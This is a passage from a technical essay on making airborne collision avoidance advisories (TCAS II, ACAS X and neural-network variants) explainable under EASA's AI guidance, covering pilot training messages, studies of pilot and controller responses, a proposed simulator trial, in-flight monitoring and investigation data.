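The frequent alerts before level-off are a good subject for such training, because a pilot who understands them can prevent many RAs. The system does not receive the altitude selected on the autopilot or the crew's clearance, so it projects the current climb forward. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to a level 1,000 feet below other traffic. At 3,000 feet per minute, it would be 20 seconds from the traffic's altitude when it reached its cleared level, which is inside the 25-second threshold. At 1,500 feet per minute, it would be 40 seconds away. This simplified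 example explains both the alert and ICAO's recommendation that crews who know of nearby traffic reduce their vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute or less in the last 1,000 feet, unless a controller has instructed otherwise.

The same knowledge could also encourage a pilot to dismiss an alert as "only a level-off RA", which would be a mistake because the pilot can't know whether the other aircraft will keep to its own level. ICAO's test for a nuisance RA depends on how close the aircraft would have come without the system, which analysts can establish only afterwards, from recorded data. Training therefore has to teach the reason for the alert together with the duty to follow it.

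Latent explainability depends on the quality of pilot training. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from the British aviation authority, records that several operational problems during the introduction of these systems were attributed to deficiencies in crew training. This supports treating training as part of the explanation. However, an applicant who plans to move most of the explanation out of the cockpit takes a risk, because the manufacturer does not control how airlines train their pilots. The applicant should at least supply the training content and state what the design assumes pilots know.

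The messages below show one way to spread the content over an encounter. The voice alerts are in use today, and the rest is invented.

| Moment | Sample message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "The system does not know that you intend to level off. Reduce your climb rate early, and follow any RA that still comes." | Lets the crew anticipate and prevent alerts |
| TA | "Traffic, traffic", with an amber circle marked "00" for the same altitude | Prepares the crew and helps them look for the aircraft |
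| RA | "Climb, climb", with 1,500 feet per minute marked in green | Starts the manoeuvre |
| Silent removal | "RA REMOVED. TRAFFIC MAY BE CLOSE." | Stops the crew from assuming that the danger has passed |
| After "Clear of conflict", on request | "Traffic was level at your altitude. Its system had selected a descent, so yours selected a climb. You passed 600 feet apart." | Helps the crew understand and report the event |

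The TA message leaves out the likely direction of the manoeuvre because most TAs lead to no RA, and the direction of an RA can depend on a message not yet received from the other aircraft. A preview such as "climb likely" would also tempt crews to manoeuvre early, which operating procedures forbid. EASA favours advance information where it prevents a startled reaction, but its example is a system that tells the crew before it lowers the landing gear, an action that is certain to follow.

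EXP-16 requires the design to let users request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it. In this scheme, the crew can request the final message once they have returned to their clearance, but the system should not offer a request button during the RA. This restriction is consistent with the objective because EASA ties requests to need and sees no such need in a time-critical situation. The message can be short because it is meant to help the crew understand what happened and write a useful report. Investigators will need far more data.

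### Making sure the explanation is true

EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance for it, so the applicant has to propose a method.

An explanation of an RA can misrepresent how the system reached its decision. Suppose software writes the message after the encounter from the positions of the two aircraft, and reports that the system chose a climb because the traffic was slightly lower. If the real cause was a coordination message that had ruled out a descent, the explanation is plausible but false. The green and red markings carry less of this risk because they come directly from the selected advisory. Any message that states a cause needs more evidence than these markings do.

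Engineers can test an explanation by changing the stated cause in a simulator and checking whether the advisory changes. For example, if the explanation attributes "Climb" to a coordination message, they can replay the encounter without that message. A different advisory would support the explanation. If the system still selects "Climb", the coordination message was not necessary for the decision, and the explanation claims too much. The test should include the costs that the system adds in flight.

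An explanation can also describe the system's reasoning accurately but misstate the facts. If the tracked altitude was 300 feet too low, a faithful message will repeat the error. The applicant can reduce this risk by writing "the system tracked traffic at your altitude" instead of "traffic was at your altitude". The longer wording is unsuitable during an RA but can be used afterwards, when it may prompt the crew to report a suspected fault.

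A neural network makes it harder to establish that an explanation is valid, because the table explains the network's advisory only where the two agree, and the aircraft may not carry the full table to check. Until the applicant can show that they agree for the encounter in question, the message to the crew should include only facts that the unit recorded directly, such as the tracked positions, coordination messages and advisories issued. The reason for the choice of advisory should be left to an analysis on the ground.

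## Testing whether explanations help pilots and controllers

Pilots lose no height if they learn the reasons for RAs in training or after an encounter, but that alone does not make the explanations useful. Only a trial can show whether pilots who have had an explanation fly RAs better than pilots who have not. Existing research covers only parts of this question. EUROCONTROL has measured how pilots respond to RAs, but not why they respond that way. NASA has tested ACAS Xr on helicopter pilots without giving them reasons for its advisories. Other researchers have tested explanations on air traffic controllers, and nearly all of the nine experts in one trial preferred the display without explanations. An applicant claiming that an explanation helps pilots will probably have to run a new trial.

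### What to compare and what to measure

In a fair test, two groups receive the same advisories, but only one receives the explanation. The other group needs to spend the same amount of time on something else, such as ten minutes of extra practice in place of a ten-minute explanation during training. Otherwise, the group that received the explanation might do better just because it spent longer thinking about collision avoidance.

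The participants should be the people who will use the system. For an airliner, that means current airline pilots flying in two-person crews, because the second pilot may catch a mistake or cause a distraction. Engineers who know the system's logic make poor participants because an explanation adds little for them.

The test encounters should include some resolution advisories that the pilot should not follow. An explanation that increases compliance is harmful if pilots also comply when the aircraft is heading for a hillside. Refusal should count as correct only when a published exception applies, such as a terrain warning, and not when the crew just suspects a false alert.

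Most of the measures needed to test explanations already exist. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, sorts pilots' responses into classes that a trial can reuse. The trial can measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

| Measure | How to take it | Sign of a harmful explanation |
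|---|---|---|
| Response time | Seconds from the RA to the first control movement | Pilots wait while they read or think |
| Direction | First change in vertical speed, compared with the RA | Pilots move the wrong way |
| Strength | Vertical speed reached, compared with the speed required | Pilots respond weakly or overshoot |
| Separation | Vertical distance at the closest point of approach | Aircraft pass closer together |
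| Workload | Task Load Index after each encounter | Pilots find the encounter harder |
| Inappropriate compliance | Share of crews that keep following an RA after a higher-priority warning | Pilots rely on the RA too much |

Ratings of trust or satisfaction cannot replace these measures. Trust is useful only if it is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong, and a single rating cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose an explanation raises compliance with sound RAs from 85 to 95 per cent, and with unsafe ones from 20 to 60 per cent. Pilots would probably report more trust, but they would be in more danger when an RA was unsafe, for example near high ground. Ratings also depend on how much people like a display when they look back on it without time pressure. They are still worth collecting, because pilots who dislike a system may switch it off.

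### How often pilots follow resolution advisories

The best evidence from real flights comes from radar. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 12 months of EUROCONTROL recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It identified 1,256 first RAs, about one for every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would go about nine years between RAs. The study assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter RA may end before the pilot can respond.

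According to the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), pilots followed only 38 per cent of the resolution advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in response to 34 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on how analysts score a response. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after the RA with the vertical speed the RA requires, and classes the response as opposite if the aircraft is moving the wrong way. Method B allows for a five-second reaction time and an acceleration of 0.25 g, and gives credit to a pilot who is still changing direction.

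The difference is large when an aircraft has to reverse its vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when its pilot hears "Descend, descend" and responds exactly as the standard assumes. Eight seconds after the RA, the aircraft is still climbing at about 50 feet per minute, so Method A classes the response as opposite, even though the aircraft reaches the required descent about three seconds later. Method B counts the response as correct throughout.

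The 38 and 34 per cent figures probably come from Method A at eight seconds, so some pilots counted as "opposite" may have responded correctly. Radar also adds errors, because it updates only every four seconds and the tracking software smooths the data. But scoring cannot explain the whole problem, because pilots often failed to fly Climb and Descend RAs correctly however long they lasted, even though compliance with some other types improved when the RA lasted 12 seconds or longer.

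Airline crews generally did better than cargo, military and business-jet crews, while aircraft type and country of registration made no significant difference. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, and they call for separate research on the reasons. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for anyone designing explanations, because an explanation can help a pilot who does not understand or believe an RA, but not one who is startled or flies the manoeuvre clumsily. In a 2017 survey they cite, many pilots admitted that crews often do not follow RAs, which suggests that some failures are deliberate, though nobody can tell from the radar data how many.

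IATA and EUROCONTROL focus mostly on training, and recommend that instructors introduce RAs as a surprise where possible. They also describe a debriefing in which a safety manager and both pilots watch an animation of the flight data. An airline could test the effect of this form of explanation after the event, but only in a simulator, since most of these pilots would not meet another RA for years.

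Flight-recorder data would remove some of the doubt about the radar data. IATA planned to add Method B indicators to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. An applicant should ask whether those figures are available before using the radar study as a baseline.

### NASA's trials of ACAS Xr with helicopter pilots

ACAS Xr can command turns as well as climbs and descents. It can also give earlier, milder alerts that mark headings and vertical speeds to avoid and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot, a function called *detect and avoid*. Smith, Rorie and colleagues, in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, tested both functions with 12 helicopter pilots in a fixed simulator of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Each pilot flew ten encounters in each of three conditions:

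| | RAs flown by hand | RAs flown automatically | Early alerts, flown by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Average response time | 2.05 s to an RA | Within 1 s of an RA | 3.87 s to an early alert |
| NMACs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAs that pilots contradicted | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Workload, from 6 (lowest) to 42 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 11.3 |

Automation saved about a second and made little difference to the outcome. Seven of the 12 pilots preferred it. The pilots could take over at any time by moving the control stick, and did so during 8 of the 120 automatic RAs, most often because the aircraft was close to the ground.

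The pilots' reasons for contradicting RAs are more useful here than the response times. In 10 of the 20 cases, a Descend RA had brought the aircraft too close to terrain, which this version of ACAS Xr could not take into account. In three cases, pilots thought they had already turned far enough, and in another three they preferred to climb or descend instead of turning. In the other four, pilots either returned to course early or ignored a vertical RA that the system had added to a turn. Overall, pilots contradicted about 7 per cent of RAs. Smith and colleagues report 7.6 per cent because they count contradictions from all three conditions but leave the third condition's 23 encounters with an RA out of the total.

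None of these reasons suggests that pilots misunderstood the instruction, and they rated the spoken RAs 4.83 out of 5 for clarity and the icons 4.92. The main problem was terrain, which the clarity ratings didn't measure. Eleven of the 12 pilots reported having to contradict the vertical guidance because of it. The system needed terrain data, and a persuasive explanation of those Descend RAs could have made matters worse by encouraging pilots to keep descending.

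A later trial supports this reading. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues put six helicopter pilots through 60 encounters each in a full-motion simulator. Half the encounters used a configuration close to TCAS II, and half used one with early alerts. In a hover, pilots did not fully comply with 46 per cent of RAs in the early-alert configuration, compared with 13 per cent in the other. The only RAs they refused in the early-alert configuration were Descend RAs near the ground, which the configuration close to TCAS II blocks below 750 feet. Neither configuration gave pilots reasons, so the difference in compliance came from the advice itself.

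"Level off" RAs are a more promising subject for explanation. During approaches to land, pilots failed to comply fully with 18 per cent of RAs, and in 82 per cent of those cases they climbed or descended when the RA called for levelling off. They seem to have doubted that such a mild manoeuvre would be enough, and training could address that doubt.

The same trial roughly indicates how much thinking about an alert delays a pilot's response. Pilots took 3 to 4 seconds longer to respond to an early alert, for which they had to choose a manoeuvre, than to an RA. By the earlier calculation, that delay would reduce the climb by 75 to 100 feet. Pilots have time for it after an early alert, which comes about 100 seconds before the closest approach. The trial is only a loose guide to the effect of explanations, because choosing a manoeuvre differs from reading a reason and the early alert was less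 urgent.

Alerting pilots before an RA may also speed up their response to it. In cruise, pilots responded to vertical RAs in 1.23 seconds on average with early alerts and 2.85 seconds without them. But this comparison is based on five pilots, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and is one of many in the paper.

*Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr* (Smith and Rorie) reports pilots' opinions from what appears to be the same six-person sample, so it is not independent confirmation. Pilots found the alerts useful and acceptable, but did not find the text banners useful. This is only weak evidence against written explanations, because the banners were part of the alert and did not give reasons for it.

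The response times in these trials are probably much shorter than an airline could expect. Pilots knew that a conflict was coming and met one every few minutes, whereas airline pilots meet one every few years. Smith and colleagues describe their times as the fastest one could reasonably expect with those controls. More importantly, none of the NASA trials compared an advisory with and without a reason. An applicant should search for experiments that made this comparison before planning a new one.

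### Explanations for air traffic controllers

Controllers have tried out explanations in software that proposes how to keep aircraft apart. In *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) used a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. The score depends on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are, and how many instructions the controller must give.

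Nine controllers with more than ten years' experience compared three displays. The "black box" showed only the proposed solution. The heat map added green areas for safe paths and red areas for dangerous ones. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and with the last safe solution if the controller delayed. The controllers rated each display from 1 to 5:

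| Statement or quality | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand, hard scenarios | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why" the algorithm proposed it, hard scenarios | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Better awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| Confidence when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

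Eight of the nine controllers preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. However, it scored lowest for confidence, the study's measure of trust, while the heat map scored highest. Measuring only trust would therefore have led to a different choice than measuring only preference. The trust result is also fragile, because with nine people, three controllers could produce a gap of 0.33 by each giving a score one step higher.

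The tie in the second row matters more, because the heat map and storyboard were meant to help controllers understand why the algorithm had chosen a solution. They made no difference to the rating for understanding in hard scenarios, and the three displays scored almost the same in easy ones. Controllers associate red with a need for immediate action and found the heat map confusing, so a clearer explanation might have scored better.

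Hurter and colleagues conclude that more explanation increases trust and awareness without making decisions less efficient. But they report only ratings and interviews, so nothing they measured supports the claim about efficiency, and the controllers rated the black box highest on all four questions about work performance. The method section also describes 16 participants aged 21 to 29 instead of the nine experts, so it is unclear which procedures applied to whom.

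The European project MAHALO varied both how much the display revealed about the automation and how closely the automation's advice matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that this match, called *conformance*, had measurable effects, whereas the amount revealed did not. The outcomes included acceptance, agreement and workload. This suggests that controllers respond more to what the advice is than to how much a display reveals about it. It does not prove that transparency is useless, because a trial, particularly a small one, can miss a real effect.

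Fennedy and colleagues asked a more basic question, namely when controllers want an explanation at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary AI system that detects a conflict and proposes a solution:

| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
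| Comparing two similar conflicts with different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Doubting whether to trust a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | None, and 1 on request |

Controllers most wanted explanations for tasks they can do after the event. Five of these eight controllers found explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system, whereas EASA expects users with little trust to want more detail. One argued that a person who distrusts a system will also be sceptical of its explanations. If that is common, an explanation cannot repair trust after a bad experience, and pilots would need to see the system perform well first.

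The interviews are limited evidence because eight people described what they would want from a system they had never used, and people often predict their own behaviour poorly. The controllers tended to rank reports and communication with supervisors as their least important goals, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). How often people want an explanation therefore does not show how much they need it.

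### How far the controller results apply to pilots

Pilots probably prefer a simple display in live operations even more strongly than controllers do. Controllers usually have minutes to resolve a conflict, yet one told Hurter and colleagues that they have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". A pilot has 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and must spend most of that time flying the manoeuvre. Controllers also favoured explanations in training and debriefings, which agrees with EASA's advice for time-critical situations. But these are preferences, and none of the studies measured whether controllers handled traffic better after training with explanations.

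Results on acceptance do not transfer between controllers and pilots because their duties differ. A controller can reject a suggestion and use another solution, so an explanation can reasonably aim to help the controller choose. A pilot must follow a resolution advisory (RA) unless a narrow exception applies. An explanation that leads controllers to reject more weak suggestions might count as a success, but the same effect on pilots could cause a collision.

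The conformance result applies only partly to RAs. A tool for controllers can be adapted to one person's preference for turns over altitude changes, but an RA cannot be tailored to each pilot because it has to be compatible with the other aircraft's RA and keep the two aircraft far enough apart. Designers can still avoid RAs that pilots generally find unreasonable, such as those that pilots refused near terrain in the NASA trials. Removing such RAs would probably improve compliance more than explaining them.

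Controllers also get more practice than pilots. They handle conflicts throughout a shift and would soon learn how a tool behaves, while an airline pilot may get one RA in nine years. An explanation for pilots therefore has to work long after training, and a trial cannot show this if it tests pilots on the same afternoon they are trained.

### A worked plan for testing one explanation

The training message proposed earlier is a good candidate for a trial. It explains why RAs occur before level-off and tells pilots to slow their climb early but still follow any RA. The trial also has to check that pilots who hear the message do not start to dismiss such RAs.

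Instructors give airline pilots ten minutes of extra training in one of two versions, assigned at random. One group hears the message with a worked example of why the alert occurs. The other practises flying a resolution advisory (RA) without an explanation. Both pilots in each test crew must have had the same version. The test takes place at their next regular simulator session, some months later, and nobody tells them to expect an RA.

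*Encounters.* Each crew flies four, above 20,000 feet where the RA threshold is 35 seconds:

| Encounter | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A | The crew climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, at the controller's request, while another aircraft descends at the same rate to a level 1,000 feet above theirs and stops there | Follow "Level off" |
| B | The same, but the other aircraft descends through its cleared level | Follow "Level off" and any later RA |
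| C | The same traffic as in A, but the controller does not specify a climb rate | Slow to 1,500 feet per minute or less for the last 1,000 feet |
| D | Over high ground, a "Descend" RA comes first, then a "Pull up" warning | Abandon the RA and climb |

Half the crews in each group begin with A and half with B, because only the first RA is a surprise. Crews cannot tell A from B when the alert sounds. If they ignore it, the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart in A but only about 500 feet apart in B, where following it increases the distance to about 1,350 feet. In both A and B, the controller's request keeps careful crews from preventing the RA by slowing down. Otherwise, only the less careful crews would receive an RA and could be compared. C separately tests whether crews prevent the RA.

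The main measure is whether the crew responds correctly to the first resolution advisory (RA), judged by Method B at 12 seconds. A crew that reacts in five seconds and slows its climb at 0.25 g will be level after about 11 seconds, roughly 850 feet below its cleared level, while a crew that ignores the RA will still be climbing. Analysts score the simulator data without knowing which training the crew had. They also record separation, workload and trust, but the result does not depend on them.

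*Size.* Suppose that 80 per cent of crews respond correctly without the message, and the applicant wants to detect a rise to 90 per cent. The usual formula for the number of crews in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two proportions. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The formula gives about 200 crews per group. It assumes that 80 per cent of crews already respond correctly, which is a guess between the poor radar results and the good results from NASA's simulators, so a small preliminary trial should check it. If the true figure is 90 per cent, detecting a rise to 95 per cent would take about 430 crews per group.

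*Pass criterion.* The applicant fixes the criterion before the first session, preferably with EASA's agreement. The message passes only if all four conditions hold, each judged on a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups:

- Correct first responses are more common in the explained group, with the whole interval above zero.
- The average response is no more than 0.5 seconds slower at the upper end of the interval, a delay that would cost about 12 feet in a climb.
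- Responses in the opposite direction are no more than five percentage points more common at the upper end.
- Failures to obey "Pull up" in encounter D are no more than five percentage points more common at the upper end.

Requiring all four makes a good explanation less likely to pass. If about 3 per cent of crews in each group make each of the last two errors, a message that works and does no harm would have just over an 80 per cent chance of passing with 300 crews per group. That would take 1,200 pilots, compared with 12 in the larger NASA trial. The applicant would therefore need one or more large airlines to include the encounters in their regular training.

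A trial meant only to show that the message does not slow pilots by more than half a second could be smaller. It would need about 35 crews per group if response times vary as little as they did in the study by Smith and colleagues. Response times will probably vary more among crews who do not expect an RA, and twice the variation would require four times as many crews.

The applicant should also decide in advance what to do if the message fails. If it meets the three safety limits but does not improve responses, it can stay in the training material, but the applicant cannot cite it as improving compliance. If the message breaches a safety limit, the applicant should withdraw it, rewrite it and test the new version on crews who have not seen the old one.

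## Monitoring the system in flight and explaining an event afterwards

Tests before approval cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. EASA's remaining explainability objectives cover operation in service. EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern the checks that the system runs on itself in flight, EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern what the crew learns from those checks, and EXP-09 concerns the data an investigator will need. A collision avoidance system can meet the recording objective fairly easily. The in-flight checks are harder, because much of what they look for takes years of flying to detect, and a pilot can make little use of the rest during an encounter.

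| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the learned component's output, based on measurements or on quantified uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within the specified limits of performance |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays at the specified level |
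| EXP-08 | A record of the results of these checks |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures that prepare the crew for the results |
| EXP-19 | Information on unsafe operating conditions, early enough for the crew to act |

Current systems already monitor themselves to some extent. According to EUROCONTROL, TCAS II software continuously validates inputs such as its own aircraft's pressure altitude, and alerts the pilot when it finds a fault. EASA's objectives cover such equipment faults, but also a unit that is working correctly and meets a situation outside its training.

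### Checking the inputs

Checking the ranges of the five inputs to the ACAS Xu networks takes a few comparisons per second but achieves little. Two of the inputs, bearing and heading, are angles that cover the full circle, so no value is out of range, and the check can't detect a bearing that is wrong by 30 degrees.

Comparing two independent sources can catch a plausible but false value, which a range check cannot. For example, ACAS Xa may use the position that another aircraft broadcasts only while its own interrogations confirm it. If the two disagree, it goes back to interrogation alone.

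Combinations of inputs are more difficult. In their work on deriving the ODD from data, Christensen and colleagues observe that the ranges of some parameters are evident, but the connections between them can be almost impossible to define beforehand. Their score for whether a condition belongs to the ODD could serve as an onboard monitor. They set its threshold using held-out data and a documented limit on how often the monitor may wrongly reject a valid condition.

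The limit on false rejections is a safety decision. Suppose an applicant sets it at 1 per cent and the monitor runs once a second for 40 seconds. If the checks were independent, a third of normal encounters would trigger at least one false rejection. Inputs from successive seconds are similar, so the true share would be lower, but still too high for a system whose alerts are so rare. A stricter limit needs more data. To calibrate a limit of one in 100,000, the applicant needs at least about 100,000 held-back examples, and dangerous encounters are scarce in recorded data. A neural network could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs instead, but Christensen and colleagues exclude this because the detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

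A monitor that looks at one flight cannot check the distribution of the inputs, because a single encounter supplies only one path through the possible conditions. Suppose the ODD assumes that 10 per cent of encounters involve a steeply descending aircraft, but in real traffic the share has risen to 15 per cent. With the error rates used for the pilot trial in the previous section, detecting the shift takes about 315 encounters. At one RA per 7,000 flight hours, that would take about 2.2 million flight hours, or nearly two and a half years for a fleet of 300 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year. Counting every aircraft that the unit tracks would be much faster, but the result would mostly describe harmless traffic.

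EASA gives drift in the distribution of inputs as an example of what an applicant might look for in data from daily operation. An applicant could therefore sensibly check ranges and combinations on the aircraft, and distributions on the ground with data from the whole fleet. However, EXP-05 calls for a system "with the ability to monitor" all of these, so the applicant should confirm that EASA accepts ground analysis for the distributions.

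### Checking the outputs

Collision avoidance performance is measured over many encounters, for example by the share that end in an NMAC, so the unit cannot measure it during a single encounter. For EXP-06, the unit can instead check each advisory against fixed rules. The advisory must be compatible with the message from the other aircraft, must not order a descent close to the ground, and must not switch back and forth. These checks catch absurd advisories, but they do not detect a poor advisory that satisfies the rules.

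Comparing every advisory with the full advisory table would be a far better test, but the table is too large to carry on board, so the manufacturer has to do this after the flight, using recorded inputs. The manufacturer can also compare the rates of alerts and reversals across the fleet with those predicted by simulations. Both methods can reveal a fault before it contributes to an accident, but neither helps the first crew to encounter it.

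### Why a gap in cost is not a level of confidence

The networks that estimate costs seem to supply a confidence indication for free, since a large gap between the best advisory and the next suggests an easy choice. In the invented encounter used earlier, the expected costs were 0.032 for "Climb", 0.062 for waiting and 0.113 for "Descend". A common formula turns such scores into percentages:

p(a) = exp(−J(a)) / Σ exp(−J(b)), summed over all actions *b*

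For "Climb" the formula gives 35 per cent. If the designers had set the cost of an NMAC at 100 instead of 1 and raised every other cost in proportion, no advisory would change, but the formula would give 95 per cent. The figure depends on the units of cost, so it cannot be the probability that the advisory is right.

An applicant first has to decide what "right" means. There are at least three reasonable answers for the same advisory:

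| Meaning of "right" | How to estimate it | Result for "Climb" |
|---|---|---|
| The network picks the same advisory as the table | Compare the cost gap with the network's largest possible error | Guaranteed if no cost is wrong by 0.015 or more |
| "Climb" is the best advisory for the other aircraft's true state | Add up the probabilities of the states in which "Climb" is best | 80 per cent |
| The aircraft will avoid an NMAC | Subtract the collision risk from 1 | 98 per cent |

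The second measure can make a sound advisory look wrong. In the earlier variant, where the other aircraft was 60 per cent likely to be climbing, the full table still advised "Climb", which would score only 40 per cent on this measure. A pilot who saw that score would probably distrust the advisory.

The third measure is the designers' own prediction, so it is only as accurate as their model of encounters. It also makes the benefit of acting hard to see, because waiting scores 94 per cent.

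The first measure is the most useful for a network that replaces the table, because it gives a yes-or-no answer that engineers can support with a proven limit on the network's error. It cannot detect a bad track, because the table would receive the same track.

Uncertainty about the other aircraft's position needs different treatment in TCAS and ACAS X. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS II does not issue an RA when the other aircraft's track is highly uncertain. ACAS X already accounts for that uncertainty when it chooses an advisory, so a monitor that rejected the advisory for the same reason would count the uncertainty twice.

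### Responding to a failed check

| Response | Where it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the advisory | The advisory is more likely to harm than silence is | The crew loses the last layer of protection |
| Issue the advisory with a warning | Hardly anywhere | The pilot has seconds to decide, and no rule for deciding |
| Fall back on the table | The network is wrong but the inputs are within the table's range | Memory, and a possible change of advisory at the switch |
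| Fall back on simpler rules, such as those of TCAS II | The inputs are outside the table's range | A second approved logic to maintain, with different advisories |
| Warn before flight or en route | The problem lasts longer than one encounter | Lost protection meanwhile, and crews who learn to ignore frequent warnings |

*Suppressing the advisory* looks cautious, but it often isn't. In the invented encounter, the collision risk was 0.020 for the right advisory, 0.098 for the wrong one and 0.056 for staying silent for now. If a flagged advisory is right with probability *q*, silence is safer only when:

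0.020q + 0.098(1 − q) > 0.056

This holds when *q* is below about 54 per cent. A monitor would therefore make this encounter more dangerous by silencing advisories that are right 70 per cent of the time. The figure for silence also assumes that the system can still alert later. If the monitor silenced the system for the whole encounter, the advisory would be worth issuing at even lower values of *q*.

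Issuing the advisory with a low-confidence warning leaves the problem to the pilot, who is least able to solve it. A pilot who hears "Climb, low confidence" still has to climb, because the published exceptions do not include low confidence. Each second of hesitation reduces the height gained by 25 feet. EASA suggests including the confidence level in explanations "as needed", and an applicant can argue that the crew does not need it during an RA.

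Falling back on the table is the best response to an error in the network, and the hybrid design already does this where engineers found disagreements before approval. It helps less with unfamiliar inputs, because the designers computed the table for the same ranges and an aircraft outside the network's domain may well be outside the table too. If the network has issued "Climb" and the table gives "Descend", switching would also reverse an advisory that the crew is already flying and the other aircraft has taken into account. The backup should therefore keep the existing direction unless the encounter requires a reversal.

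### What the crew should know

EXP-19 calls for information that lets the crew take "appropriate corrective action in a timely manner". The only appropriate action during an RA is to follow it, so the objective makes most sense for conditions that last minutes or hours.

Current systems cover some of these conditions. ACAS Xa warns the crew if the transponder unexpectedly goes to standby, unless the aircraft already gives that warning. In the Brazilian collision described at the start, one crew did not know that its transponder had stopped.

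In very dense traffic, units limit their transmissions to avoid overloading the shared radio frequency. EUROCONTROL notes that this may reduce the surveillance range to as little as 5 nautical miles, also with no indication to the crew. If this happened at 15,000 feet with two aircraft closing at 700 knots, the unit would first detect the other aircraft about 26 seconds before the closest approach. The TA would have been due at 45 seconds and the RA at 30.

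On a plain reading, EXP-19 would require a warning here, but it seems better to teach crews this fact in training than to show it on the display. The warning would appear routinely near busy airports, where crews are already occupied, and they could do little in response beyond looking outside and keeping vertical speeds moderate. Telling the controller would not help much either, since controllers must provide separation without relying on the aircraft's collision avoidance equipment.

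For EXP-18, the applicant has to turn such choices into procedures. The messages in this example are invented:

| Situation | Message | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault before departure | "RA UNAVAILABLE" | Apply the airline's rules for flying without the system |
| Lasting loss of RAs en route | "TRAFFIC ALERTS ONLY" | Look out, and reduce vertical speed near other traffic |
| Short range in dense traffic | None | Expect late alerts, as taught in training |
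| Failed check during an RA | None | Fly the displayed RA |
| After an RA from the backup logic | "RA FROM BACKUP. REPORT EVENT." | File a report so that the airline keeps the data |

The unit should make the change in the second row between encounters, not during one, because other aircraft's systems will treat this aircraft as unequipped after the change.

### What an investigator needs

EXP-09 requires the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses of this data. An airline monitors safety in its own operation, the applicant looks across the fleet for departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators reconstruct an accident or incident. Only the investigators' use needs a crash-protected recorder. One recorder may serve all three uses. EASA often prefers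 a dedicated recorder to storage inside the AI-based system.

For accidents, EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, to find unexpected behaviour, and to identify when communication or cooperation between the system and the user broke down. Applied to an RA, this gives the following list:

| Item | Question it answers | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and broadcasts from other aircraft | What information reached the unit? | Sometimes the unit's own memory; ground radar gives a separate view |
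| State estimate and its uncertainty | Where did the unit place the other aircraft? | Not in the messages sent to the ground |
| Cost of each advisory, with penalties added in flight | Why this advisory? | Not in the messages sent to the ground |
| Versions of the software, table and network | Which logic was running? | Ground stations can obtain the system's type and version |
| Messages to and from the other aircraft | Had one direction been ruled out? | Partly in reports to the ground |
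| Mode, altitude limits and active warnings | Was the unit free to issue an RA? | Depends on the aircraft's recorder |
| Advisories seen and heard | What was the crew told to do? | Voice recorder; RA reports to the ground |
| Crew response | Did the crew comply, and how quickly? | Flight data and voice recorders; radar, less precisely |
| Results of the in-flight checks (EXP-08) | Did the system detect a problem? | Nothing comparable for a learned component |

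The items in the second and third rows matter most for explaining ACAS X or a network, but the aircraft need not store them all. EUROCONTROL describes both TCAS II and ACAS Xa as deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. An investigator who has the inputs and the exact versions can replay the encounter on the ground to recover the state estimates and costs. The recording has to begin when the unit first tracks the other aircraft, because each estimate builds on earlier ones. For a network, the replay also has to reproduce the airborne processor's rounding.

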